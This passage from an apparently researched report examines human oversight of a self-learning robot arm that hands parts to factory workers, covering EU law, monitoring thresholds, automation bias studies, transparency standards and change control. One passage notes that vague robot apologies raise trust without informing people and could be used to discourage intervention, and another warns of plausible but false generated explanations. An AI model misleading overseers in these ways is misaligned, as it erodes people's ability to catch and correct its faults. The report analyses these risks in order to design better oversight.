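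*Somatic Safety* (2025) illustrates how much effort it takes to stay ready to intervene. At a workshop in February 2024, dancers moved alongside robot arms while other people stood by with red buttons. In one recorded scene, a button operator followed the tip of an arm with her eyes and cut the power in time when it came close to a dancer's thigh. The arrangement needed one person per robot whose only job was to watch. One participant said that, even with practice, it was "really hard to see the consequences" of the robot's movements.

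The group then discussed whether the button should go to an expert in robotics or an expert in dance. A factory has the same choice. The engineer knows what the arm can do, but the worker at the bench knows what a normal approach looks like and is the one within the arm's reach, so both need a way to stop it.

### Four overseers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them. It separates real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over a longer period and redesign or retrain it. It also adds a layer of compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In the handover cell, four people or groups do this work.

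| Who | Acts within | Information needed | Authority and control | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Seconds | Where the arm is going next, and whether it is learning | May stop the arm or refuse a part without asking; has a stop control and a reset button within reach | An approach slow enough to respond to |
| Supervisor | A shift | Numbers of stops, resets and lost detections in each cell | May switch off learning or close the cell, even if output suffers | A few minutes at fixed points in the shift |
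| Engineer | Days | Old and new settings side by side, with test results | May reject a change or restore an earlier version | Reserved hours every week |
| Employer | Weeks, before use and after serious events | The risk assessment, the integrator's limits and reports from staff | Decides whether the arm is used, on which parts, and with learning on or off | A decision before production depends on the arm |

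Authority is the easiest of these to get wrong. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need both the understanding to recognise a problem and the control to act on it. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output may be able to shut down the cell but still be reluctant to do so over a few strange approaches by the robot. The employer can help by excluding the hours of a justified stop when calculating the production target.

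The arm changes its settings after every handover, and no engineer can approve hundreds of changes a day. A workable compromise is to let the arm adapt freely within, say, 5 centimetres of the last approved position and hold larger changes until the engineer has reviewed them. With 20 workers and four stored numbers for each, three for position and one for pace, the engineer has 80 numbers to review, which is manageable if software lists the biggest changes first.

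### Monitoring without staring

Article 14 calls for people to monitor the system, but the Machinery Regulation lists avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" among the ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account when reducing fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. This isn't an outright ban, but a cell that is safe only if somebody watches the arm for eight hours would be hard to justify under that principle.

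The two rules are compatible if software monitors continuously and people respond to events. The cell could count how often the detector loses track of somebody who is still at the bench, for example by comparing the detector's output with a pressure mat's. The supervisor would check the count at the start of a shift and after breaks, and get an alert in between only if it rose sharply.

The alert threshold strongly affects whether a supervisor can investigate every alert. Suppose each arm makes one handover a minute, or 480 in a shift, and a supervisor is responsible for ten arms. If the software flags 1% of handovers, the supervisor gets 48 alerts, one every ten minutes. Most will probably be harmless, and after a week the supervisor may dismiss them without looking. Flagging 0.1% reduces this to about five alerts, which leaves time to investigate each one but misses some early signs. The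 Regulation somewhat supports the stricter threshold, since it requires that the information needed to control a machine not overload the operator.

### Looking without seeing

People who check a reliable machine may check less well even when they appear to be trying. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to search 320 images of circuit boards for defects, which took about 90 minutes. One group worked alone. The other received images that a robot arm had supposedly already marked, though the researchers had scripted the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects were unmarked. People working with the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

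Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each image, took about the same time and rated their own effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people in the robot group looked at the defects without really processing them. They compare this with a study in which most pilots looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation. Supervisors would therefore learn very little about the quality of oversight from how busy people seem.

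The statistical evidence is not strong. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same score would give about 0.07. The task, quality inspection, also put nobody at risk. But the participants all had a background in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and probably knew about over-reliance. If they over-relied anyway, the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for may offer little protection.

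The human check was still worth having. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects, and the human check reduced that to about 1.7, whereas people working alone missed around 20% of all defects. However, the person is not an independent second detector, because the robot and its checker tend to miss the same defects. Multiplying the robot's miss rate by that of a person working alone predicts only about 0.8 missed defects, less than half the actual number.

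The engineer who reviews the handover settings is in a similar position, because nearly all the settings will be fine. One remedy is to mix in a few bad settings that never reach the arm and count how many the engineer catches. This keeps the review from becoming a formality and makes the engineer's contribution visible. Cymek and colleagues summarise research on human teams which finds that people put in less effort when nobody can tell who contributed what.

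### After the robot makes a mistake

Trust also changes when people see a robot fail. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot that was made to fail in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or carried on without having gripped the piece. After the first failure, average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale. Later failures changed it little, and whether the robot repeated one type of failure or went through all three made no significant difference to trust.

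People trusted the robot more when it admitted that it had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, but admitting to a freeze made no significant difference. Worryingly, a vague "Something might have gone wrong with me", followed by a request that the person fix any problem, raised trust about as much as an accurate diagnosis and a repair.

Higher trust is not necessarily good for oversight. The vague apology gave people almost no information about the fault, and the robot was no more reliable afterwards. A manufacturer could use such messages to make workers less inclined to intervene. The experiment doesn't show how people would react to a dangerous error, since none of the failures could hurt anyone and none of the participants had worked with robots before.

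*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that an apology only partly restored people's belief in the robot's abilities, and that as few as two errors made them less willing to give it tasks again. The paper recommends that repeated errors automatically trigger a more cautious mode, such as asking for human confirmation. In the handover cell, two aborted approaches in a row could return the arm to its last approved settings until the worker confirms that it may continue, which is better than an apology because it changes what the arm does.

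Taking over from a robot is harder than checking its work, since the person has to understand the situation and act within a short time. Most published takeover times come from automated driving, which is too different from manual work for the figures to carry over. An integrator can measure takeover times for workers instead. *Designing for gender, age & proficiency* describes a suitable set-up, in which two robot arms interrupt a seated person's main task at unpredictable moments, up to 30 seconds apart. The integrator could add an occasional faulty approach at a harmless speed and time how long workers take to look up, recognise the fault and stop the arm.

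### Does oversight give false comfort?

Some critics think lawmakers and companies expect too much of human oversight. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, one expert complains that too many people see oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about an AI system once a person looks over it. He adds that human judgment can also be poor, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

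Gaube and colleagues support oversight but warn that a bad design creates an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The handover cell could easily have this problem if its manual said that the worker must monitor the arm and stop it if necessary, because the worker has only 0.05 seconds to do so. The manufacturer could add that instruction at no cost, and after an injury it would make the worker look careless.

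Article 14 offers only partial protection against this. It requires a system that people can "effectively" oversee but sets no measure of effectiveness, so a firm might try to comply by providing a stop button and an hour of training. Gaube and colleagues propose the more demanding test of whether oversight makes harm less likely or less severe.

A firm can test this by staging faults. It might let a stored handover point drift by 10 centimetres, or hide a person from the detector while the arm moves at a harmless speed, and record how often somebody notices and responds in time. Such tests can reveal that a form of oversight fails, but can't establish that it is highly reliable. If people catch all of 20 staged faults, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. This method could not demonstrate performance level d for a human overseer.

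The critics are right that a worker can't be relied on to stop a fast arm in an emergency, because training can't shorten the arm's stopping distance. The case for oversight is much stronger where people have more time. An engineer can catch a handover point that drifts towards a worker's face over several days, because the trend is visible in the data and there are hours to act on it. If tests show that an overseer can't oversee the robot effectively, the integrator should slow the arm or put it behind a fence rather than rewrite the manual.

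### Workers as teachers

Everyone who takes a part from the handover arm also trains it, often without thinking of it that way, and some of what it learns will be wrong. Suppose two workers share one login and take turns at the bench, one taking parts at a height of 1.3 metres and the other at 1.0. With the learning rule described earlier and a learning rate of 0.2, the stored height ends up alternating between about 1.13 and 1.17 metres, which suits neither worker. Each update is correct, but the shared login combines two people's preferences in one stored height.

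Ratings also have problems. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, screened 199 records and found 20 studies that trained a robot with real people's feedback and examined the effects on both the people and the robot. Many were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and the larger studies did not recruit the robots' intended users. Many counted how much feedback people gave, but only one measured trust and only one measured perceived safety. The review also notes that people's answers depend on how feedback is collected, for example on which two movements they are asked to compare.

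Coroiu and colleagues then tested the timing of ratings with 44 people in virtual reality. They sorted crates that a humanoid robot delivered and took away, and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. One group received a prompt after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt, while the other could open the rating window at any time.

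| | Prompted by the system | Started by the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of positive ratings | 93% | 78% |
| Link with how safe people felt, according to a later questionnaire | Weaker | Stronger |

The prompts produced more data without a measurable increase in mental workload, but the ratings were less informative about whether people felt safe. A robot trained on them could register good performance while its co-workers were uneasy. Part of the difference may come from the experiment's design, as Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge. The prompt appeared just as a task ended, when people may have rated more generously, and an automatic stop prevented collisions, so the distance was always technically "sufficient". The experiment also didn't use the ratings to train a robot, so it can't show that better timing leads to safer behaviour.

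For the handover cell, the results support a button that workers can press whenever an approach bothers them. Not pressing it should count as missing information, not as approval. Four other participants gave no ratings, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. A factory still has to account for workers who give no feedback, because they may be the least comfortable with complaining.

Permission to teach the arm should vary by worker. The Machinery Regulation allows a control system to restrict certain functions to certain categories of operator. A sensible division would let each worker teach a personal position and pace but let only trained staff demonstrate new paths, in a separate mode limited to 0.25 metres per second. Neither group could change the integrator's locked limits or the person detector. A visitor or a temporary worker without a profile would get the default settings,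 with learning switched off.

Before a demonstrated path goes into use, software can check it against the limits, and the arm can run it with nobody nearby and then with a dummy part. The engineer compares the result with the old path and approves or rejects the new one. It also helps if somebody other than the demonstrator tries the new path, because a tall worker may not notice that it passes close to where a shorter colleague's head would be.

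Repeating the correct handover is a poor way to undo what a robot arm learned from an unusual one. If the arm shifts its stored handover position a fifth of the way towards each new one, a single handover 30 centimetres from the usual place moves the stored position by 6 centimetres, and after five normal handovers it is still 2 centimetres off. Restoring the saved position corrects the error at once. With a neural network, engineers usually can't remove the effect of a single demonstration by changing a few parameters. They have to reload the previous version, or delete the demonstration and retrain, and both are possible only if the firm kept the old model and recorded which demonstrations went into each version.

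### Who sets the pace

The ergonomic principles in the Machinery Regulation also include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". In practice, a robot that learns its pace from the worker can also push the worker to change pace, even though it appears to comply with this principle.

Suppose the arm brings a part every 30 seconds and updates this interval after each handover, again with a learning rate of 0.2. The worker sees the arm waiting, hurries a little and finishes in 1% less time than the current interval. Each handover then shortens the interval by 0.2%. If this continues for 200 handovers, the interval falls to about 20 seconds. A real worker would eventually reach a limit, but the arm would then keep delivering parts at that pace. It would slow down only if the worker let it wait, which is hard to do with a supervisor nearby.

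The integrator can break this loop by setting a minimum interval that learning cannot shorten. The arm could also wait until the worker asks for the next part, or put two or three parts on the bench in advance so that the worker never feels it waiting. Alternatively, it could slow down by itself but speed up only if the worker agrees. The EU's framework directive on safety at work also requires employers to adapt work to the individual, particularly to relieve monotonous work and work at a predetermined rate.

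Workers have little legal power to refuse an adaptation. The Machinery Regulation requires that correction be possible but doesn't give workers the right to make it. Article 14 of the AI Act gives the ability to override or reverse the system's output to the people assigned to oversee it, who might all be supervisors. The framework directive protects workers who leave their station because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger, but a handover that is slightly too quick or too close rarely qualifies. Beyond that, much depends on national law, collective agreements and the employer's goodwill.

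A reset button at the bench would solve most of the problem. It would restore the last approved settings without requiring the worker to give a reason, and a switch beside it would turn off learning for that worker while the arm kept working. The reset should take effect from the next approach, since a sudden change of path during a handover could itself be dangerous. If the reset made each handover 2 seconds slower, the cell would lose 16 minutes in a shift of 480 handovers, or about 3%.

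Resets are also useful evidence. If half the workers on a shift press the reset button after an update, the engineer has a good reason to review the update. This works only if workers feel free to press the button, so the supervisor should see how many resets the cell had but not who made them.

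## What workers must be told and shown

To notice when something is wrong and use a stop or reset button sensibly, a worker needs some idea of what the arm is supposed to do. It helps to tell the worker what the arm will do next, why, and what has changed since they last used it. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) describes a scale of transparency that starts with a robot's basic plan, then adds its reasons, and then the outcomes it predicts. The scale does not include past changes, which matter much more for a robot that learns than for one with a fixed program.

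### What the law requires

Under Annex III, section 1.1.6(g) of the Machinery Regulation, a self-evolving machine should, where relevant, communicate to operators "what it is going to do and why" in a way they can understand. This ergonomic principle includes no test of whether operators understand, so a manufacturer might argue that a status light is enough.

Mahler points out that the machine must respond appropriately to "people" but need only communicate its plans to "operators". He thinks technical standards should specify who needs which details. In the handover cell, the worker at the bench needs to know where the next part will arrive, while somebody walking past mainly needs to know that the arm is about to move.

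The AI Act's transparency rule is aimed at employers. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover its accuracy, the conditions that reduce accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. For the handover cell's detector, the instructions could include a separate detection rate for workers in wheelchairs. They must also cover software updates and any changes the provider predetermined at the first conformity assessment.

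These requirements will apply to machinery only through the planned delegated acts. Even then, they cover what employers receive, while general workplace safety law mainly determines how much of it workers are told. A European standard could help manufacturers with the wording. The *Transparency guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers to a draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, which is still in development.

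### Different information for different people

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency separately for five audiences. The draft, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), has a scale from 0 (none) to 5 for each audience. The published version keeps five levels per audience, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

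| Audience | Basic transparency | More demanding transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Users | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Answers to "why did you just do that?" and "what would you do if…?" |
| Bystanders and the public | A robot that people cannot mistake for anything else | Warnings and information about the data it collects |
| Safety certifiers | Documents on how the designer tested the system | A simulation, source code and details of the training data |
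| Accident investigators | A recording of the robot's surroundings | A log of decisions and the reasons for them |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Evidence of quality management | An ethical risk assessment and audit trails |

A robot complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a sales claim of compliance means little unless it lists the levels reached. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels according to the risk.

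A "what would you do if…?" function would be more useful for the handover arm than a better manual. A worker could ask what happens if somebody kneels beside the bench, and the software would simulate the arm's response and show the result. The simulation has to use the current controller and settings, because a manual written before installation describes the arm before it has learned anything. The user levels that Winfield and colleagues list do not include a report of later changes.

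### Showing the next movement

Every way of signalling a movement needs its own calculation and has its own weakness.

| Means | What the software must compute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Movement that reveals its goal early | How likely each possible goal looks from the path so far | A detour around an obstacle looks like a different goal |
| Lights | The next action, reduced to a few codes | The light shows the original plan after the safety filter has changed the command |
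| Path projected onto the bench | The path for the next second or two, in the bench's coordinates | The controller changes its plan, or somebody knocks the projector |
| Augmented reality | The same path, adjusted to the position of the worker's head | The graphics draw attention away from real hazards |
| Speech | A true sentence that ends before the movement starts | The plan changes while the sentence is playing |

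Movement needs no extra hardware. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, distinguish predictable movement, which matches an observer's expectations, from legible movement, which makes the goal easy to infer early. A simple model of the observer is

P(goal) ∝ e^(−βd)

where d is the detour that the path so far would involve if the arm were heading for that goal, and β is how strongly the observer expects efficient movement.

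Suppose two workers stand 60 centimetres apart on the far side of the bench, 80 centimetres from the arm, and β is 10 per metre. If the arm heads straight for the worker on the right, the model gives a 74% probability after 30 centimetres that this worker is the goal. If the arm first swings further to the right, at 42 degrees instead of 21, the probability after the same distance is 86%, and the whole path is only 3 centimetres longer. The integrator has to check that the wider curve stays within the arm's permitted region and away from anyone standing on that side.

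Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of robot signal in an online study. Each of the 210 participants watched ten of 78 short videos of Spot, a four-legged robot, and predicted what it would do next. Without a signal, they were right about 14% of the time, no better than guessing among the six possible answers. Accuracy rose to 44% with body movements such as leaning, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding a second signal to speech, text or lights did not improve accuracy.

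People's confidence did not reliably match their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, confidence averaged 4.7 without a signal and 4.2 with body movement, even though people predicted three times as well with body movement. When two signals contradicted each other, confidence was no lower than without any signal. Differences in trust were not statistically significant. A worker who sees a light point left while the arm leans right may therefore not become more cautious.

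The high scores for text and speech partly reflect the design of the test. The robot displayed or spoke phrases such as "TURNING LEFT", and "Turn Left" was one of the possible answers. Viewers also had nothing else to do, whereas a worker may be busy fitting a bracket. Even so, viewers got about one answer in eight wrong with text, so a signal can't replace a speed limit or a safe stopping distance.

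Speech is also slow for a fast bench. A two-word phrase takes roughly a second, and in that time an arm moving at 1 metre per second crosses most of the bench. The phrase would have to start well before the movement, and a worker would hear it 480 times in a shift. Speech seems better suited to rare events, such as the arm taking an unusual path.

*A Service Robot's Guide to Interacting with Busy Customers* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people accept projected arrows more readily than flashing lights. In a narrow hallway, newcomers preferred a robot that told them what to do, while experienced users preferred one that only announced what it intended to do. The paper warns that such studies assumed people were giving the robot their full attention.

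Augmented reality, which places graphics in the worker's view, may not make the worker more aware of the surroundings. *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (Qu, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 people working with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room of about 9 by 7 metres. The robot searched for stations, and the people followed it to solve word puzzles there. Some wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's path on the floor up to 4.5 metres ahead, while others saw the same information on a phone. The researchers interrupted the task three times to ask participants about the robot and about hazards such as a remote-controlled car and an overhead obstacle.

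The glasses helped people perceive the robot, but did not improve their understanding of it, their predictions of its next actions, or their awareness of the room. Eye tracking showed that people looked less at the map but shifted that attention to the graphics, which may explain the lack of improvement. With only 30 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, and the task was not assembly. Still, the results are a reason to put signals on the bench, where the worker is already looking, and to keep them small.

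*Visual Proactivity* (Bo, Bejarano and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment to the handover cell, which tested visual signals while people handed objects to a robot. The paper compares reactive, anticipatory and proactive robots and reports that effective visual signals improved coordination. The signals were also intended to influence what people did, which could distort what an adaptive cell learns. If a light marks the planned handover point, the worker will probably reach for it, and the software will record that point as the worker's preference. Repeated handovers could then reinforce an awkward position indefinitely. To avoid this, the integrator can switch the marker off for some handovers and have the software learn only from those.

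Signals are also harder to get right with a learned policy that computes only the next short movement, because a path projected two seconds ahead is then a forecast. One solution is to make the display binding. If the controller's next movement would take the arm more than, say, 5 centimetres off the displayed path, the arm stops and the software displays the new path before the arm continues. The arm loses some flexibility, but the worker can rely on the display. The display also has to show the movement after the safety filter has checked it, not the learned controller's original command.

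### Reasons, and whether they deserve trust

Some reasons for a robot's behaviour are easy to report accurately. If the arm slows because the detector measured a person at 0.9 metres and the protective distance is 1.09 metres, a screen can show both numbers. This explanation is accurate because the speed controller used those numbers to slow the arm.

A neural network that chooses movements from camera images has no such readable rule. Developers can train a second model to describe the network's behaviour in plain language, but a plausible description may be wrong. Suppose the arm pauses and the screen shows "Paused because you reached for the part", when the cause was a reflection on the bracket. An engineer can test the explanation by replaying the recorded images with the worker's hand edited out. If the network still commands a pause, the hand was not needed for the pause. The engineer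 should try several edits, because an unnatural image can change the network's output.

IEEE 7001's definition of transparency would exclude the false explanation. Winfield and colleagues write that the information must be honest and relevant to the causes of an action. They also acknowledge that generated explanations can introduce errors, and cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model.

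In *Trust by Design*, Merchán-Cruz, Gabelaia and colleagues (2025) argue that transparency supports "calibrated trust", meaning justified confidence, because users can verify what a system does. Their framework draws on existing literature and example scenarios, not a new experiment. The argument is convincing when workers can check the explanation, as with a displayed distance, but much weaker when the explanation is a fluent sentence about a neural network. In the puzzle experiment by Tabatabaei and colleagues, even a vague apology raised trust.

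To find out whether explanations help, a firm has to test them on a faulty arm as well as a sound one. Suppose that without explanations, workers accept 90% of good approaches and 40% of staged faulty ones. If explanations raise these figures to 95% and 60%, workers trust the arm more but catch fewer faults. If the figures instead become 95% and 20%, the added trust is justified. A questionnaire that only measures how much workers trust the arm could give the same result in both cases.

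Merchán-Cruz and colleagues also recommend drills that deliberately expose users to AI errors so they learn to correct them. At the handover bench, a few slow, staged faults would probably teach workers more about the arm's limits than a generated paragraph of reasons for its actions. Explanations of the neural network are better given to the engineer, who has the time and recordings to check them.

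### When yesterday's expectations are wrong

After a few thousand handovers, a worker reaches for the part without looking. This is efficient until the arm's behaviour changes. A fleet update might move the handover point by 10 centimetres overnight, or a line leader might approve new settings while the worker is away on holiday. The arm's signals can also become less clear, because a worker can recognise early where the arm is heading only if they know its possible goals.

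EU machinery law does not explicitly require a message to the worker in such cases. Under section 1.1.9 of Annex III, the machine must identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. An inspector can use a software version number, but it doesn't help a worker predict where the next part will arrive.

A change notice could appear when the worker logs in:

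| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What changed | Parts now arrive 4 cm lower and 3 cm closer to you than on Tuesday |
| Learned from | Your last 60 handovers |
| What stayed the same | The arm's top speed and the area it can reach |
| How to undo it | Press the reset button to restore the settings approved on Tuesday |

The notice at login should cover changes since that worker's last shift, not since yesterday. It should also add up small changes. If each handover moves the stored point by half a millimetre, 100 handovers can move it 5 centimetres without triggering a rule that reports only single changes above 1 centimetre. A threshold for the total change since the last notice solves this. One notice per login is also less likely to overload the worker than a message after every handover.

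The software can trace a change in handover settings exactly, because a simple rule produced it. If a colleague demonstrated a new path, the notice can attribute it to a trained colleague, without a name, and mention the engineer's approval. For a retrained neural network, the engineer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded situations and list the biggest differences in the arm's movements. This list is more informative than "learned from data at 40 other plants", which is true but not very helpful. It won't explain why the network changed, but it will prepare the worker for what the network now does.

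Some workers will dismiss the notice without reading it, so the arm should also show them the change. It could make its first approach at 0.25 metres per second. Over a path of 0.85 metres, this takes about 2.5 seconds longer than at 1 metre per second.

The case for change notices rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Cohen et al. and Qu et al. studied people's understanding of a robot's current plan, not how they responded after its behaviour changed. An integrator could test the notices by letting workers get used to one handover point, moving it by 10 centimetres while the robot runs at a harmless speed, and comparing how often people reach for the wrong place with and without a notice.

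### What the cell knows about the worker

A notice based on a worker's last 60 handovers also reveals that the cell recorded those handovers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force for such data. When an employer collects workers' data, the GDPR requires it to tell them the purpose and legal basis, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data. It must also explain their rights, including the right to see and correct the data and to complain to an authority. Merchán-Cruz and colleagues add that workers should know how algorithms use the data.

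For personal handover settings, a general sentence about "improving the robot" is not enough. Posture, gaze and pace can reveal different things:

- Posture determines the height of the handover, but a sudden change may reveal a sore back. If the employer uses it to infer a medical problem, it becomes health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly.
- Gaze can show whether the worker is looking before the arm approaches. The software needs it for a moment and can then delete it. Using it to infer emotions would generally fall under the AI Act's ban.
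- Pace sets the interval between parts, but managers may also want it for performance reviews. An employer that collected it for comfort cannot simply reuse it for discipline, and workers should know in advance whether supervisors can see it.

Merchán-Cruz and colleagues recommend asking for consent wherever possible. At work, consent is a weak legal basis because workers who depend on their employer may not feel free to refuse. The employer will usually need another basis, but it can still let workers decline a profile and use the default settings, with learning switched off and no lower rating as a result.

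Workers also need to know how long the employer keeps the data. Mahler notes that the GDPR allows firms to keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires, while the Machinery Regulation requires firms to keep certain safety records for a year and does not mention the GDPR's limit. The employer might delete ordinary video at the end of the shift, keep the current handover settings while the worker uses the cell, and store the required safety records separately. The employer should tell workers all three periods.

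Workers should also be told before their data leave the plant. If the manufacturer uses pooled handover data to train a model for its whole fleet of robots, deleting a worker's profile later will not remove its influence from the trained model. The employer can avoid much of this problem by sharing only statistics that don't identify anyone, or by keeping personal settings in the robot cell. *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) lists a separate standard, IEEE 7005, for transparent data governance by employers.

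Visitors and cleaners never log in, so they won't see a notice on the screen. A sign at the cell can show them where the camera is, what it records and whom to ask about the recordings.

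## When a learned change needs a new safety assessment

A manufacturer signs the declaration of conformity for a machine as it is on that day. The handover arm then changes its stored settings up to 480 times in a shift, and its supplier may send a new person detector every month. Eventually, the machine on the shop floor differs from the one the manufacturer assessed. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, a substantial change creates a "new" system that needs a new assessment, while changes that the provider determined and assessed beforehand do not require one. The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction but sets the boundary differently.

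### Planning for what the robot will learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires an assessment of hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. An integrator therefore has to assess the robot arm as delivered and the foreseeable hazards that could arise as it changes.

This is manageable for the handover settings. If each of a worker's four stored numbers has a lower and an upper limit, there are 16 combinations of extremes, and the integrator can test all of them with the heaviest permitted part. The worst case may lie between the extremes, for example where the arm could trap a hand against a tray, so an engineer also has to look for such points. The assessment should also cover known ways learning goes wrong, such as when a worker leans back from the arm and so teaches it to come closer.

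A general-purpose model is much harder to assess, because nobody can list everything it might do. The manufacturer's documentation is useful if it states what can change, how far, and which tests cover those limits. Writing only that "the robot may adapt to its users" would include every later change without assessing any of them.

### Substantial modification, condition by condition

Under Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation, a change is a substantial modification only if it meets all the conditions in the first column below.

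| Condition | Handover point rises 10 cm within the assessed region | Employer retrains the detector, which then misses more kneeling workers | Employer fits a gripper with sharp fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or digital change after sale or first use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manufacturer did not foresee or plan it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creates a hazard or increases a risk | Perhaps slightly | Yes | Yes |
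| Requires guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength | No | Depends on the remedy | Probably |
| Substantial modification? | No | Depends on the remedy | Probably |

Under the condition about protective measures, whether the retraining was a substantial modification depends on what is needed to make up for the worse detector. It was one if the employer needs to connect a laser scanner to the safety controller, but probably not if slowing the arm or reloading the old detector is enough. This is odd because the danger to a kneeling worker is the same in both cases.

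A change that does not meet the definition must still comply with the ban on hazardous changes to settings. If a notified body has certified a type of detector, the manufacturer must also report modifications that may affect its conformity, and each such modification needs an addition to the certificate.

A certificate lasts at most five years, so a supplier that retrains its detector every month might need 59 additions to the certificate before it expires. Such a supplier may prefer to have the notified body approve its quality system instead.

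There is little official guidance. The industrial supplier knew of no official decision aids for the new Regulation and recommended continuing to use those for the old directive, such as an interpretation paper from the German labour ministry. IBF Solutions lists substantial modification among the topics that working groups are reviewing for the new guide.

### Changes agreed in advance

The AI Act's definition is broader in one respect, because it does not depend on whether the change requires new guards or protective devices. Under Article 3(23), an unplanned change is substantial if it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose. A retrained detector that misses more people could therefore qualify because it is less accurate, regardless of how the problem is fixed.

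Article 43(4) exempts predetermined changes to systems that keep learning from a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report with support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026) similarly describes controlled learning in which the provider defines the permitted updates and expected performance changes.

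Since July 2026, neither article has applied to high-risk AI in machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry over Article 43(4). It does have to reflect the rules on technical documentation, which may bring back part of the same idea. Those rules refer to Annex IV of the AI Act, under which providers describe planned changes to a system and its performance, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) points out. An integrator might then have to document its planned changes without any express guarantee that they will not need a new assessment.

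American medical device law offers a clearer model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. According to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, retraining that follows the plan's protocol and meets its acceptance criteria needs no new marketing submission. A plan for the handover detector could allow retraining on new images from similar benches if the camera and network design stay the same and each version passes a fixed set of tests. Changing the camera would require a new assessment.

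The main difference is that the FDA authorises the plan in advance, whereas a machine manufacturer that assesses its own product can decide alone which changes it has "foreseen". If a notified body is involved, it might list permitted updates in the certificate's conditions, but the Regulation does not specify whether such a list could replace approval of each update.

Even an approved plan can miss effects on other systems. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the scores to set alarm thresholds after surgery. The first provider retrains its system under a declared plan and improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The second system then receives scores unlike those used to validate it, and its alarms may become less reliable although nobody has changed it.

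The same could happen in the handover cell. Suppose a new detector finds more people but measures their positions 10 centimetres less accurately. The protective distance must then grow by 10 centimetres, or the arm may stop too late. The plan for the detector must therefore include tests of the speed control and the safety filter.

### Sorting changes to the handover cell

A practical test is to compare the worst result a change could produce with what the integrator has already validated. If that result stays within the validated limits and the change does not affect the safety functions, the arm can adopt it by itself. If the change alters a value used in a safety calculation, an engineer should repeat the calculation and check that the existing protection is still sufficient. A change that alters a safety function, adds a new kind of hazard or requires new protection needs a new safety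 assessment before use.

| Change | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New handover height within the permitted region | Nothing further | The integrator tested the limits of the region |
| Part that is 4 kg heavier | Engineer's review | In the earlier example, the permitted contact speed for the torso falls from 0.39 to 0.32 m/s |
| New gripper | Reassessment | It may have different edges and places where it can trap a finger |
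| Retrained person detector | Reassessment | The old test results describe a different network |

A part's weight can also require a reassessment if it exceeds what the arm or its mounting can safely carry. A part needs no further review if its weight is within a range the integrator has validated and the cell selects the right speed for that weight.

This is an engineering test, so its results do not always match the legal categories. A retrained detector needs new evidence even if the retraining does not count as a substantial modification. But as CERRE notes, the Commission's Blue Guide on product rules does not require firms to repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. For example, a new detector does not change how hard the gripper closes, so tests of gripping force need not be repeated.

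### From new data to a released version

In Intertek's *When Machines Learn* (2025), the safety engineer Paul Yu writes that companies tend to overlook how to keep each software or model update compliant. He also says that mature tools and harmonised standards for validating evolving behaviour are lacking. The procedure below applies common software practice to the person detector. It is a reasonable design, but there is little published evidence of how well the whole procedure works on collaborative robots.

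1. **Collect.** The cell saves images in which the detector missed somebody or gave an uncertain result. People label the images and keep some of them out of training for use in tests.
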